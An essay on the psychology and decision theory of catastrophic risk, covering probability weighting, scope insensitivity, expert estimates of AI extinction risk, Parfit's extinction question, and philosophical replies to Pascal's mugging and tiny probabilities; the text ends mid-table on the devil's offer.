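A low estimate of the risk does not easily explain why most Americans took no action on nuclear war in the 1980s. In a Pittsburgh survey, people put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at about one third, and people in a Chicago sample put it at one half. Nationally, about 70% rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. Most still wrote no letters, signed no petitions and joined no organisations. Those who became active thought about nuclear war far more often than other people and believed that political action could prevent it.

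### The weight people give to a stated probability

Experts on AI often give their warnings as probabilities, but people do not weigh a possible loss in proportion to its probability. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) asked 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and sure amounts of money. A 5% chance of losing $100 is an average loss of $5, yet the typical student would accept a sure loss of $8 to avoid it. A 95% chance of losing $100 is an average loss of $95, but the typical student would accept a sure loss of only $84 to avoid it. The students seemed to give too much weight to the small chance and too little to the large one.

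Tversky and Kahneman described this with a weighting function, which converts a stated probability p into the weight it has in a decision. For losses it is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ (gamma) measures how far a person departs from the stated figure. When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. The median student had a γ of 0.69. For a 1% chance, the top of the fraction is 0.01^0.69, or 0.042. The bottom is (0.042 + 0.993)^1.45, or 1.051. Dividing one by the other gives a weight of about 4%.

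| Stated chance of a loss | Weight in the decision | Weight divided by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| 5% | 11.1% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 17.0% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 45.4% | 0.9 |
| 90% | 77.5% | 0.9 |

Someone who gives a 1% chance a weight of 4% still believes the chance is 1%, but chooses as if it were higher.

As a result, people respond weakly to differences between small probabilities. A rise from 1% to 5% multiplies the risk by five but the weight people give it by less than three. Eliminating a risk also seems worth more than reducing a larger one by the same amount. Cutting a risk from 5% to zero removes 11 points of weight, while cutting it from 10% to 5% removes only six. No policy is likely to remove the danger from AI entirely, so if the formula applies, people will tend to undervalue policies that reduce it.

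The formula may not describe how people judge the risk of extinction. The students chose between hypothetical sums of up to $400, and Tversky and Kahneman thought the formula fit reasonably well only for probabilities between 5% and 95%. They warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether. In their own experiment, most students chose to pay to avoid an unlikely loss, but three of the 25 usually preferred to gamble on it.

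### Unlikely losses that people ignore or dread

McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people bid real money for insurance against losing $4. When the chance of loss was well above 1%, the average bid was close to the average loss. At 1%, the bidders split between those who bid nothing and those who bid far more than the insurance was worth. The split remained after fifty rounds of practice and when the researchers raised the loss to $40.

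An average may therefore not describe any individual bidder. A 1% chance of losing $40 is an expected loss of 40 cents. If half the bidders offered nothing and the other half offered $3.20, the average bid would be $1.60, four times the expected loss. That would look like the 4% weight in the table, even though no bidder had given the risk that weight.

Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, found a similar division with much larger stakes and very small probabilities. Many people would pay nothing for insurance, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the researchers left the probability vague, fewer people refused to pay, and those who would pay offered more. Raising the vague probability a thousandfold had almost no effect on these amounts. People's worry about the loss influenced what they would pay much more than their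 estimate of its probability did.

People who pay nothing to insure against an unlikely loss may have a threshold below which they treat a risk as zero. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) offers this as one explanation for a series of experiments in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. Customers of a German insurer behaved similarly, preferring to insure bicycles against theft rather than property against floods, even after allowing for the expected losses. This is odd if insurance is meant to protect people from losses they could not afford.

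The people who pay too much may be reacting as *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) describes. When a risk arouses strong emotions, people focus on the outcome and largely disregard how unlikely it is. In one experiment, people demanded about as much money to accept a 1% chance of a painful but harmless electric shock as to accept a certain one. In another, after researchers vividly described how arsenic in drinking water causes cancer, people offered about as much to remove a risk as to remove one ten times greater.

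Both reactions leave people almost indifferent to an expert's exact figure. A doubter may treat 5% as zero, and a frightened believer may feel the same about 1% as about 20%. One could test whether people are taking the figure into account by asking if they would change their behaviour if the number were ten times larger or smaller.

People who learn the odds from their own experience tend to give rare outcomes too little weight, the opposite error to Tversky and Kahneman's students. The psychologists Greg Barron and Ido Erev found this when they had people choose repeatedly between two options with unknown odds and see the result each time. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found it when they let people try out the options freely before making one choice that counted. Part of the reason is that people may never have seen the rare outcome. Someone who tries an option 20 times has an 82% chance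 of never seeing an event that has a 1% chance each time. When people in a later experiment were told the odds in advance, they were more sensitive to rare outcomes in the early rounds but still underweighted them in later ones.

Someone thinking about AI has both kinds of information, warnings from experts and years of harmless use. If these results carry over, a warning of a 5% chance might affect Elena at first but matter less to her as she kept using AI at the pharmacy without incident. Her experience would also be a poor sample of the danger, since a catastrophe would probably come from systems more capable than hers. But the experiments involved small sums of money and events that sometimes happened, so they are only a rough guide to how people treat the risk of a catastrophe that could happen only once.

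### Expert estimates of the chance of catastrophe

The probability of a catastrophe from AI may not be small. Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares report that the 1,321 researchers who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

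The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures. Five researchers who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60% would have the same median and mean. The median better reflects what a typical researcher thinks. Someone who trusts all the researchers equally should adopt the mean, which is about the risk of dying in one round of Russian roulette.

Another group in the same survey answered a narrower question, about a catastrophe of this kind caused by human inability to control AI. Their median was 10%, twice the median for the broader question. The narrower event cannot be more likely, because any such catastrophe would also count as one caused by AI. The researchers surveyed may have fallen for the conjunction fallacy because the mention of a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. Rounding may also explain some of the gap, since people tend to choose 5% or 10% rather than a number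 like 7%.

Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 0.38%, about a thirteenth of the researchers' 5%. The tournament's question set a deadline and left out disempowerment. This may explain part of the difference, but probably not most of it, because the superforecasters also gave much lower estimates than the AI experts who answered the same question.

Some prominent individuals have since given higher figures. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in December 2024 that he saw a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years. In September 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" in September 2026 but gave no number. Journalists seek out such people partly because they are worried, so their statements do not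 show how far researchers' opinions have moved since 2023.

All these numbers can change enormously with the format in which people have to answer. The Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the chance that humanity would die out by 2100 from any cause. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others answered with odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events such as being killed by lightning, and their median was 1 in 15 million. A percentage scale may discourage people from going below 1%, and the examples may have pulled the other answers down, so it is unclear whether either figure reflects what people thought. AI researchers are presumably more used to probabilities, but Grace and colleagues asked them for percentages too.

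The disagreement between experts affects which experimental findings are relevant. A 5% chance is just within the range where Tversky and Kahneman's formula works, and we would expect people to give it too much weight. A 0.38% chance is far below that range, and at such low probabilities some people panic while others see no risk at all.

### Fermi, Rabi and the "remote possibility"

People who accept the same probability can disagree about whether it is small. In early 1939, physicists had just learned that uranium atoms could split. Szilard suspected that each split might release neutrons that would split more atoms, setting off a chain reaction that could power a bomb. He later recalled that the physicist Isidor Rabi had raised this with Enrico Fermi, the leading expert on neutrons, who replied "Nuts!" Fermi explained that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, which he put at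 ten per cent when Rabi asked what he meant.

Rabi answered that ten per cent was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". He said that if he had pneumonia and a doctor told him there was a remote possibility that he would die, and it turned out to be ten per cent, he would get excited about it.

Rabi did not dispute the estimate. A physicist deciding which hypothesis to believe takes a 10% chance to mean that the idea is probably wrong, but a patient takes it as a reason to call a specialist. Rabi's comparison exaggerates a little, because the 10% was the chance of a chain reaction, and someone would still have had to build a bomb and use it before anyone died.

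Within weeks, experiments showed that splitting uranium releases neutrons, and in December 1942 Fermi ran the first reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Fermi's 10% estimate may still have been reasonable, since one in ten possibilities given that probability should turn out to be real. Szilard thought they differed mainly over what it meant to be cautious. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was to assume that one would work and take precautions.

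## How people respond to very large numbers of deaths

People's concern about a disaster grows far more slowly than the number of deaths, and in some experiments it does not grow at all. Most people also think that human extinction would be only somewhat worse than a catastrophe that killed most of humanity. Ignoring the number of deaths is hard to defend, but the common view of extinction may not be a mistake. That depends partly on whether it is a loss if future people are never born.

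### Paying to save birds

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. American law lets governments charge polluters for harm to wildlife, including wildlife that nobody visits. One way to price this harm is to survey people about what they would pay to prevent it, and Exxon hired economists to find out whether such surveys could be trusted.

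In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) tested whether people would pay more to save more birds. They questioned shoppers at two malls in suburban Atlanta about migrating waterfowl that die in ponds of waste oil. Wire nets over the ponds would prevent the deaths but make petrol and other goods more expensive. The shoppers wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000.

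The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. The answers varied widely, so the $8 difference between the smallest and largest programmes has a margin of error of about $29 either way. Even at the top of that margin, saving a hundred times as many birds would have raised the average payment by less than half. William Desvousges later recalled that he had expected the survey to pass this simple test.

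Researchers have found the same scope insensitivity when the victims are human. *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) cites a British survey in which people offered only 29% more for a road safety programme that would prevent three times as many injuries, and a laboratory study in which people would pay no more to save ten times as many lives.

### Why the number makes so little difference

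Kahneman and colleagues argue that people picture one typical victim, perhaps an exhausted bird soaked in oil, and that their feeling about this picture determines how much they offer to pay. The picture is the same whether it stands for 2,000 birds or 200,000. People judge painful medical procedures similarly, remembering how bad a typical moment was and largely ignoring how long the pain lasted.

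People take account of numbers when they can compare them. In one experiment, each participant judged several animal species whose populations had fallen by different amounts, and gave more to those with larger declines. But a larger decline increased donations by about the same amount for a well-loved species as for an unpopular one. If people were multiplying the value of each animal by the number lost, the increase should have been greater for the species they loved.

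Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch had earlier proposed that people in these surveys are buying moral satisfaction, the good feeling of contributing to a cause. A gift of $25 may feel equally good whatever it achieves. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, replied that motives are irrelevant to an economist, provided that people really would pay. That is a fair answer if the aim is to calculate what Exxon owes in damages. But if people are paying for a good feeling, we can learn little from their offers about how bad they think the deaths are.

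These two explanations are hard to tell apart, because someone moved by the picture of a dying bird would presumably also feel good about helping it. When Kahneman and Ilana Ritov asked visitors to a San Francisco museum about 37 public problems, the problems came out in much the same order whether people said how much they would pay, rated each problem's importance or predicted how satisfying it would be to contribute.

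A third possibility is that people respond to proportions. The Atlanta questionnaires also described the deaths as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent" of the 8.5 million waterfowl on the migration route. Shoppers who looked only at the percentages would have seen three small numbers. After trimming the most extreme answers, Carson found that people offered about $8.50 more for each additional percentage point of the birds saved. By this estimate, saving almost none of the birds would be worth about $47 a year and saving 2% about $64, so proportions may have had some influence, but the amounts still rose by only about a third.

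Proportions also affect how people value human lives. In experiments published in 1997 by David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues, students placed a higher value on aid that would save 4,500 refugees from disease when the refugees' camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. Participants also said how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve $10 million. The median answer was 9,000 if a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 if it threatened 290,000. Participants already knew how many people a programme would save, so they didn't need the proportion as a possible sign of how well it worked.

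### Whether better surveys remove the effect

Carson, who had worked on Alaska's claim against Exxon, blamed the survey method. Shoppers filling in a form at a mall may not read it closely, and many of those in Atlanta were young. He listed more than 30 studies in which separate groups valued different amounts of something, such as clean water or protected forest, and offered significantly more for the larger amount. Some apparent failures also had sensible explanations. People in one survey offered less to preserve all of Kentucky's horse farms than to preserve 75% of them, probably because they did not believe anyone could save them all.

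However, the increase in what people offer can be significant and still be far too small. *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation* (Desvousges, Mathews and Train, 2012) found that most studies gave no way to judge whether the increase was large enough, and criticised one survey for an increase that was too small. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, who had carried out that survey, replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016) that the critics had misinterpreted it.

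The surveys do not seem to have improved with time. Burrows, Newman and colleagues (2017), in *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*, found that 49% of studies from 1987 to 2001 failed a scope test, compared with 59% of those from 2001 to 2016. For 21 studies they could also calculate an elasticity, which measures how strongly payments respond to the amount:

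payment for k times as much = original payment × k^elasticity

An elasticity of 1 means people pay ten times as much for ten times the benefit. Nine of the 21 studies had an elasticity below 0.1, so ten times the benefit raised payments by less than 26%. Only three were above 0.5. The bird survey's elasticity is about 0.02.

Carson is therefore right that the bird survey is an extreme case, but even in carefully designed surveys, people have not responded in proportion to the amount at stake. For environmental goods this may be reasonable, since a family with one clean lake nearby gains less from a second. That reasoning is much weaker for human deaths, because the thousandth victim loses as much as the first.

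### Psychic numbing

Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, uses the term "psychic numbing" for the way people's feelings fail to keep up with the number of victims. If all lives are equally valuable, a graph of the harm against the number of deaths is a straight line. Slovic argues that people's feelings follow a concave curve, which rises steeply at first and then flattens. A simple curve of this kind is

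felt importance of n deaths = n^a

When a is 1, this is the straight line, and smaller values give flatter curves. If a is 0.5, the felt importance is the square root of the number of deaths. The first death raises it from 0 to 1. The millionth raises it from √999,999 to √1,000,000, an increase of 0.0005. The first death therefore feels 2,000 times as important as the millionth.

| Deaths | Straight line (a = 1) | Square root (a = 0.5) | Very flat curve (a = 0.1) |
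|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 2 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 1,000 | 4 |
| 8 billion | 8 billion | 89,000 | 10 |

In the last column, the death of everyone alive is only ten times as important as the death of one person. That looks absurd, but if payments reflect how important people feel a problem is, *a* equals the elasticity in the surveys, and nine of the 21 environmental studies had even flatter curves.

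Some evidence of numbing comes from outside the laboratory. *Negative Perception of the COVID-19 Pandemic Is Dropping* describes an analysis by Bhatia and colleagues of news articles and social media posts, which found more fear and anger in texts that mentioned fewer deaths. This may have little to do with numbing, though, because a report of one death is often about a murder, while large numbers often appear in dry official statistics.

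### One victim and many

Slovic and others have also made the stronger claim that compassion can fall as the number of victims rises. They argue that people can pay attention to one person and imagine that person's situation, but find this harder with a group. In *Compassion Fade* (2014), Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues concluded from experiments on charitable giving that the decline may begin with the second victim. They reversed it by describing several victims as a single unit.

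In the best-known experiment on individual victims, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic paid people $5 to fill in a survey and then invited them to give some of it to a charity. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, and those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14. Adding the statistics to Rokia's story reduced the average gift to $1.43. However, the number of victims was not the only difference between the two appeals, because readers also learned Rokia's name and saw her photograph.

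Later results are mixed. In *The effects of embodying wildlife in virtual reality on conservation behaviors*, people who saw one endangered sea turtle gave $2.90 and people who saw seven gave $1.86, but only 60 people took part. *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports no difference between charity appeals about one victim and about many. In 2023 Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the Rokia experiment with about 1,000 people and hypothetical donations, and found no advantage for the named child. Hypothetical donations may arouse less feeling than real ones, but with that many people, an effect as large as the original should have shown up.

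The evidence that concern grows too slowly as the number of deaths rises is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it falls. If a single identifiable victim does arouse more concern, warnings about AI are at a disadvantage, because a catastrophe that has not happened has no identifiable victims.

### Parfit's question about extinction

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and he asked which difference is greater. Parfit expected most people to choose the difference between peace and 99% dead. He thought the difference between 99% and 100% was much greater, because extinction would also end everything humanity might have gone on to do.

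In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked a version of this question to 2,507 people, who were members of the British and American public and students at Oxford. In a preliminary study, 78% of American respondents said that human extinction would be bad, and most felt strongly that it should be prevented.

The main studies replaced nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and 99% with 80%, to make it more plausible that humanity could recover. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. Schubert and colleagues counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the last two.

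Other groups answered altered versions of the question. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras. In another, it killed nobody but left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children. In a third, participants read a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived, even after losing most of its members. In the last, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness, beginning after a period of recovery if 80% had died.

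| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – |
| Very long and good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The figures are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad. All differences from the standard question were statistically significant except for sterility in the United States. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long term. When the victims are zebras, or when nobody dies, people feel less for the individuals affected and have more attention left for the loss of the species.

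People may give the common answer simply because they leave future generations out of the count. This is a more ordinary explanation than Yudkowsky's suggestion that the idea of extinction puts people into a "different mode of thinking". With 8 billion people alive, a catastrophe that kills 80% kills 6.4 billion, and extinction kills another 1.6 billion. Someone who counts every death equally and considers nothing else will say that the first loss is four times as large as the second. People do not need to be numb to give this answer, though psychic numbing would make the difference even greater. On the square-root curve, the first 80% of deaths account for 89% of the felt importance of extinction.

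People may also have doubted that humanity would recover. The standard question did not mention recovery, and a world that had just lost 80% of its people might collapse completely. Anyone who gave the survivors less than a 50% chance of recovering could care enormously about the future and still choose the first step, because most of the future's expected value would already be lost when the 80% died. The reminder mentioned that recovery was possible, and the promise of a good future guaranteed it, so some people may have changed their answers because they became more confident that the survivors would recover. A version that mentioned recovery and nothing else about the future would show how many.

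Another weakness of the comparison is that only people who ranked the outcomes as expected answered the second question. Among the Oxford students, that was 66% of those who got the standard version and 85% of those promised a good future, so the two groups may not have been comparable.

Schubert and colleagues also recruited people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of the 28 who answered the standard question, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. This belief may have led them to the cause, or they may have adopted it afterwards, since Parfit's argument is well known among people who work on existential risk.

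### Later surveys in the United States and China

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people directly about extinction rather than repeating Parfit's question. In two American surveys and one Chinese survey, 66% to 70% of participants said that extinction within the next 100 years would be bad. Most of the others called it neither good nor bad, and 7% to 9% called it good.

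Americans also rated a list of reasons why extinction might be good or bad. The strongest reasons for thinking it bad included the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. People therefore care about the future when they see it on a list, which supports the idea that many who answered Parfit's question hadn't thought of it.

Coleman and colleagues also tested whether a comparison would make the size of the loss clearer. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it should be society's highest priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a risk to everyone in a city of one million. The comparison lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, so the number of deaths evidently made some difference when people had a smaller disaster to compare with extinction.

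Yet the people who had considered the city were no more willing than the others to put preventing extinction ahead of health care, education and other present needs. Coleman and colleagues suggest that such priorities may be fairly fixed. People may also believe they have a stronger duty to those suffering now, a possibility the surveys did not examine closely.

### Whether the common answer is an error

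Thinking that 200,000 deaths are hardly worse than 2,000 is a mistake on almost any view of ethics, but some philosophers would defend the common answer to Parfit's question.

Some people hold that an event can be bad only if it is bad for someone. On this view, extinction would be terrible for the 8 billion people who died, but those who were never born would not exist to miss anything. Similarly, most of us do not think that a couple harms a child by deciding not to have one. Schubert and colleagues asked Americans whether the world becomes better when a happy person comes into existence, and the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral.

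On this view, we would have no reason to regret humanity dying out if everyone alive freely and cheerfully agreed to have no more children, since nobody would be harmed. Many people would still feel that something of great value had been lost.

According to Parfit and Bostrom, what would be lost is the lives of all the people who could have followed. Bostrom's conservative estimate is that 10¹⁶ people, or ten million billion, could still live. Suppose that humanity would certainly recover from the deaths of 80% of its members, and let w be the weight of one future life compared with one present life. The two steps in the question are then

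no catastrophe to 80% dead = 6.4 billion

80% dead to extinction = 1.6 billion + (w × 10¹⁶)

The second step is larger whenever w is more than about one two-millionth. So on Bostrom's figures, anyone who gives future lives any noticeable weight has to agree with Parfit.

The calculation assumes that future lives would be worth living. If they would mostly be miserable, extinction would be less bad, and might even be better than survival. Participants seemed to see this connection. The better they expected the future to be, the worse they considered extinction. Valuing future lives so highly also seems to give us a strong reason to create as many happy people as possible, even if that requires considerable sacrifice from us, which is an uncomfortable consequence.

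Someone can also find extinction uniquely bad without counting unborn people. Scientists, artists and parents have worked for centuries on things they expected others to continue, and extinction would make all of that work come to nothing. Coleman and colleagues' participants seem to have been thinking of something like this when they chose the loss of human progress as one of their strongest reasons.

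The common answer is therefore an error only for people who would change it after thinking about the future. In Britain, the reminder raised the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad from 23% to 50%. If thinking about the future caused that rise, rather than the news about recovery, about a quarter of participants had overlooked something that mattered to them. Half still gave the common answer after the reminder, and they may simply disagree with Parfit.

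Elena, the pharmacist, does not have to settle this dispute to accept the fourth judgment, that an AI catastrophe would be far worse than ordinary disasters. Even if future generations count for nothing, human extinction would kill about a hundred times as many people as the Second World War did. The dispute matters more when she compares extinction with a pandemic that would kill a billion people, or with a future in which AI ruled humanity permanently but killed hardly anyone. Judged by deaths alone, that last outcome would seem minor, although humanity could lose nearly as much of its future as it would through extinction.

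## When it is reasonable to ignore a tiny chance of an enormous loss

It can be reasonable to ignore a tiny chance of an enormous loss, although philosophers have found no rule for doing so that avoids strange results in other cases. Such a rule would seldom justify ignoring the risk from AI, because many experts put the chance of a catastrophe at several per cent. However, the chance that any one person's action will prevent the catastrophe is usually tiny.

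### Expected value

The standard way to weigh a loss against its probability is to multiply them. The expected value of an action is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. Suppose an action lowers the chance that 8 billion people die by one in a billion. Then

lives saved in expectation = 8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 8

Anyone who goes by expected value should prefer this action to one that saves seven people for certain. Many people would save the seven instead, because this action would almost certainly change nothing and the seven would die.

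In *In defense of fanaticism* (2020), Wilkinson describes a donor who can either spend $2,000 on bednets, which is certain to prevent one death from malaria, or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives to exist, so it has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson finds this conclusion hard to accept but defends it.

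People often justify using expected value by its long-run results. A casino that makes thousands of bets at favourable odds will almost certainly profit. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that a person lives only once and makes too few decisions for luck to even out. Someone who took the one-in-a-billion action every day for eighty years would have about a 1 in 34,000 chance of making a difference. Wilkinson replies that in moral matters we should count everybody's decisions. If ten million people each lower the risk by one in a billion, together they lower it by one percentage point, saving an expected 80 million lives.

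Another, more practical reason for distrust is that nobody can measure a probability of one in a billion, and the action might do harm. If the action has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by one in a billion and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected benefit falls from eight lives to 0.16.

### Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of eternal life is reason enough to believe in God. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) presents a version without infinite rewards. A stranger threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless he is given five dollars. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of 7.6 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

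The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the argument works even if there is only a tiny chance that he isn't. One formal version of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, gives a hypothesis a starting probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Adding an arrow to the number of victims takes only a few more bits, so it lowers the probability only slightly while increasing the number enormously. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to reason this way would let such threats override everything else, whereas a person would laugh and walk on. He had no solution, but said he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay.

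*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story with smaller numbers. A mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers Pascal a deal. Pascal's wallet holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to him. He puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days in return for the wallet.

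expected gain = (10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶) − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal can find no flaw in the arithmetic and hands over his wallet.

### Doubting the promise

Perhaps Pascal should believe the mugger less as the promised reward grows. If doubling the reward at least halves the probability of payment, the expected gain can never exceed a fixed amount. Pascal reasons like this about money. He allows a 1-in-1,000 chance that the mugger would repay him tenfold, but a much lower chance of getting 20,000 livres, since he doubts that the mugger has that much.

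The philosopher Peter Baumann extended this reasoning to magic. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010) objects that the mugger would use the same magic to produce any number of happy days. Pascal's doubt should then be about the magic, and if he thinks there is any chance it is real, a larger promise is no harder to believe than a smaller one.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a penalty that does grow as fast as the mugger's promise, which Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* calls a "leverage penalty". Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of a trillion others. If only one person in a trillion is, anybody's starting probability of being that person is one in a trillion, and that probability shrinks as the number at stake grows. Yudkowsky objected that no evidence could ever convince someone who applied this penalty strictly. Even if the mugger tore open the sky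 and showed the machinery behind it, the victim would still have to conclude that it was a trick.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, propose instead that Pascal consider "many muggers". For all he knows, some other magician would reward him just as much for keeping his wallet, and the two remote possibilities roughly cancel out. But with stakes this high, even a slight imbalance would decide what he should do. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, thinks it would be suspiciously convenient if such chances always balanced exactly.

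These replies are strongest against someone who offers only his word. Researchers who warn about AI can point to measurements and experiments that other people can repeat, so the size of the claimed danger isn't a sufficient reason to disbelieve them. The idea that opposing chances can cancel out is still useful, because money given to make AI safer may also help a company build it faster.

### A ceiling on value

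Economists have usually preferred to put a limit on how much any outcome can count. For example, Pascal might value n happy days at

utility = n / (n + 10,000)

One day is then worth about 0.0001, and no number of days is worth more than 1. Economists call utility with such a limit bounded. The mugger's offer is worth at most 10⁻¹⁶, so Pascal keeps his wallet.

A ceiling on how much an outcome can matter makes good sense for money or holidays, but it is harder to defend for other people's lives. If there is a limit to how bad deaths can be, the last billion deaths in a catastrophe may count for almost nothing, and psychic numbing would then be ethically correct.

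A ceiling can also make a decision today depend on ancient history. If the total value of the world is what has a ceiling, then how much a rescue adds depends on how much good there has been already. An official choosing between a safe plan and a risky one might have to ask an Egyptologist how happy people were under the pharaohs. Wilkinson argues that everyone who rejects fanaticism faces this problem or another at least as bad. (Fanaticism, in decision theory, is the view that a small enough chance of a large enough good can outweigh any certain modest good.)

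A ceiling on value also doesn't always justify ignoring a tiny chance of extinction. Tarsney, in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026), considers someone who expects humanity to survive and flourish. In most of the futures this person imagines, the world is already close to the ceiling, so saving one more life adds next to nothing. Even a minute reduction in the risk of extinction can then be worth more than saving a life.

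### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

The simplest reply to the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed a limit of 1 in 10,000, because that was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, and such men did not worry about it. Monton's own limit is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is 200 billion times smaller. The action that saves eight lives in expectation has a chance of success between these limits, so Buffon would ignore it, while Monton would count it in full.

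Nicholas Smith, another philosopher, argues that such a limit is unavoidable. People can't calculate every probability exactly, so any rule they can follow must allow small errors, including treating a tiny probability as zero. Wilkinson answers that the same tolerance would apply to the limit itself. If people may ignore probabilities below one in a million, we also have to tolerate someone who ignores a probability of two in a million, then three, and eventually any probability at all.

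A more serious problem is that small risks add up. Buffon's man has a 3.6% chance of dying within a year and a 31% chance of dying within ten, even if he never becomes frailer. If he ignores the risk afresh each morning, he will never make a will. Or suppose that ten AI companies each make 100 changes a year to their systems for ten years, and that each change independently has a 1-in-20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Every change is below Buffon's limit. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

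1 − (1 − 1/20,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

The companies could apply the limit to their total risk instead, but somebody would have to decide which total to use. One company's risk is 0.5% for a year but only about 0.01% for a week, which is Buffon's limit, so anyone who wants to ignore a danger can do so by dividing it into small enough parts.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, find the same problem with outcomes. "Ten years of happy life" can be described as one outcome with a probability of one half, or as many slightly different lives, each improbable enough to ignore. They describe a better method, tail discounting, which ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only a small slice of probability at each end. But this method is odd too, because near the cutoff a difference of a trillionth of a per cent in probability can matter more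 than any number of lives.

Tail discounting would also do little to justify disregarding the risk from AI. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, it is far too high to fall in the ignored tail, and lowering it by one in a billion counts in full. Barrett prefers to ignore tiny probabilities of *making a difference*, however likely the outcome is. That is closer to how most people feel about long shots, but it brings back the problem that small effects add up. Ten million people could each ignore a one-in-a-billion chance of making a difference and together give up a full percentage point of risk reduction.

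### The devil's offer

Beckstead and Thomas also proved that every theory has problems of this kind. In their story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives a 99.9% chance of ten years. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
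|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹'⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

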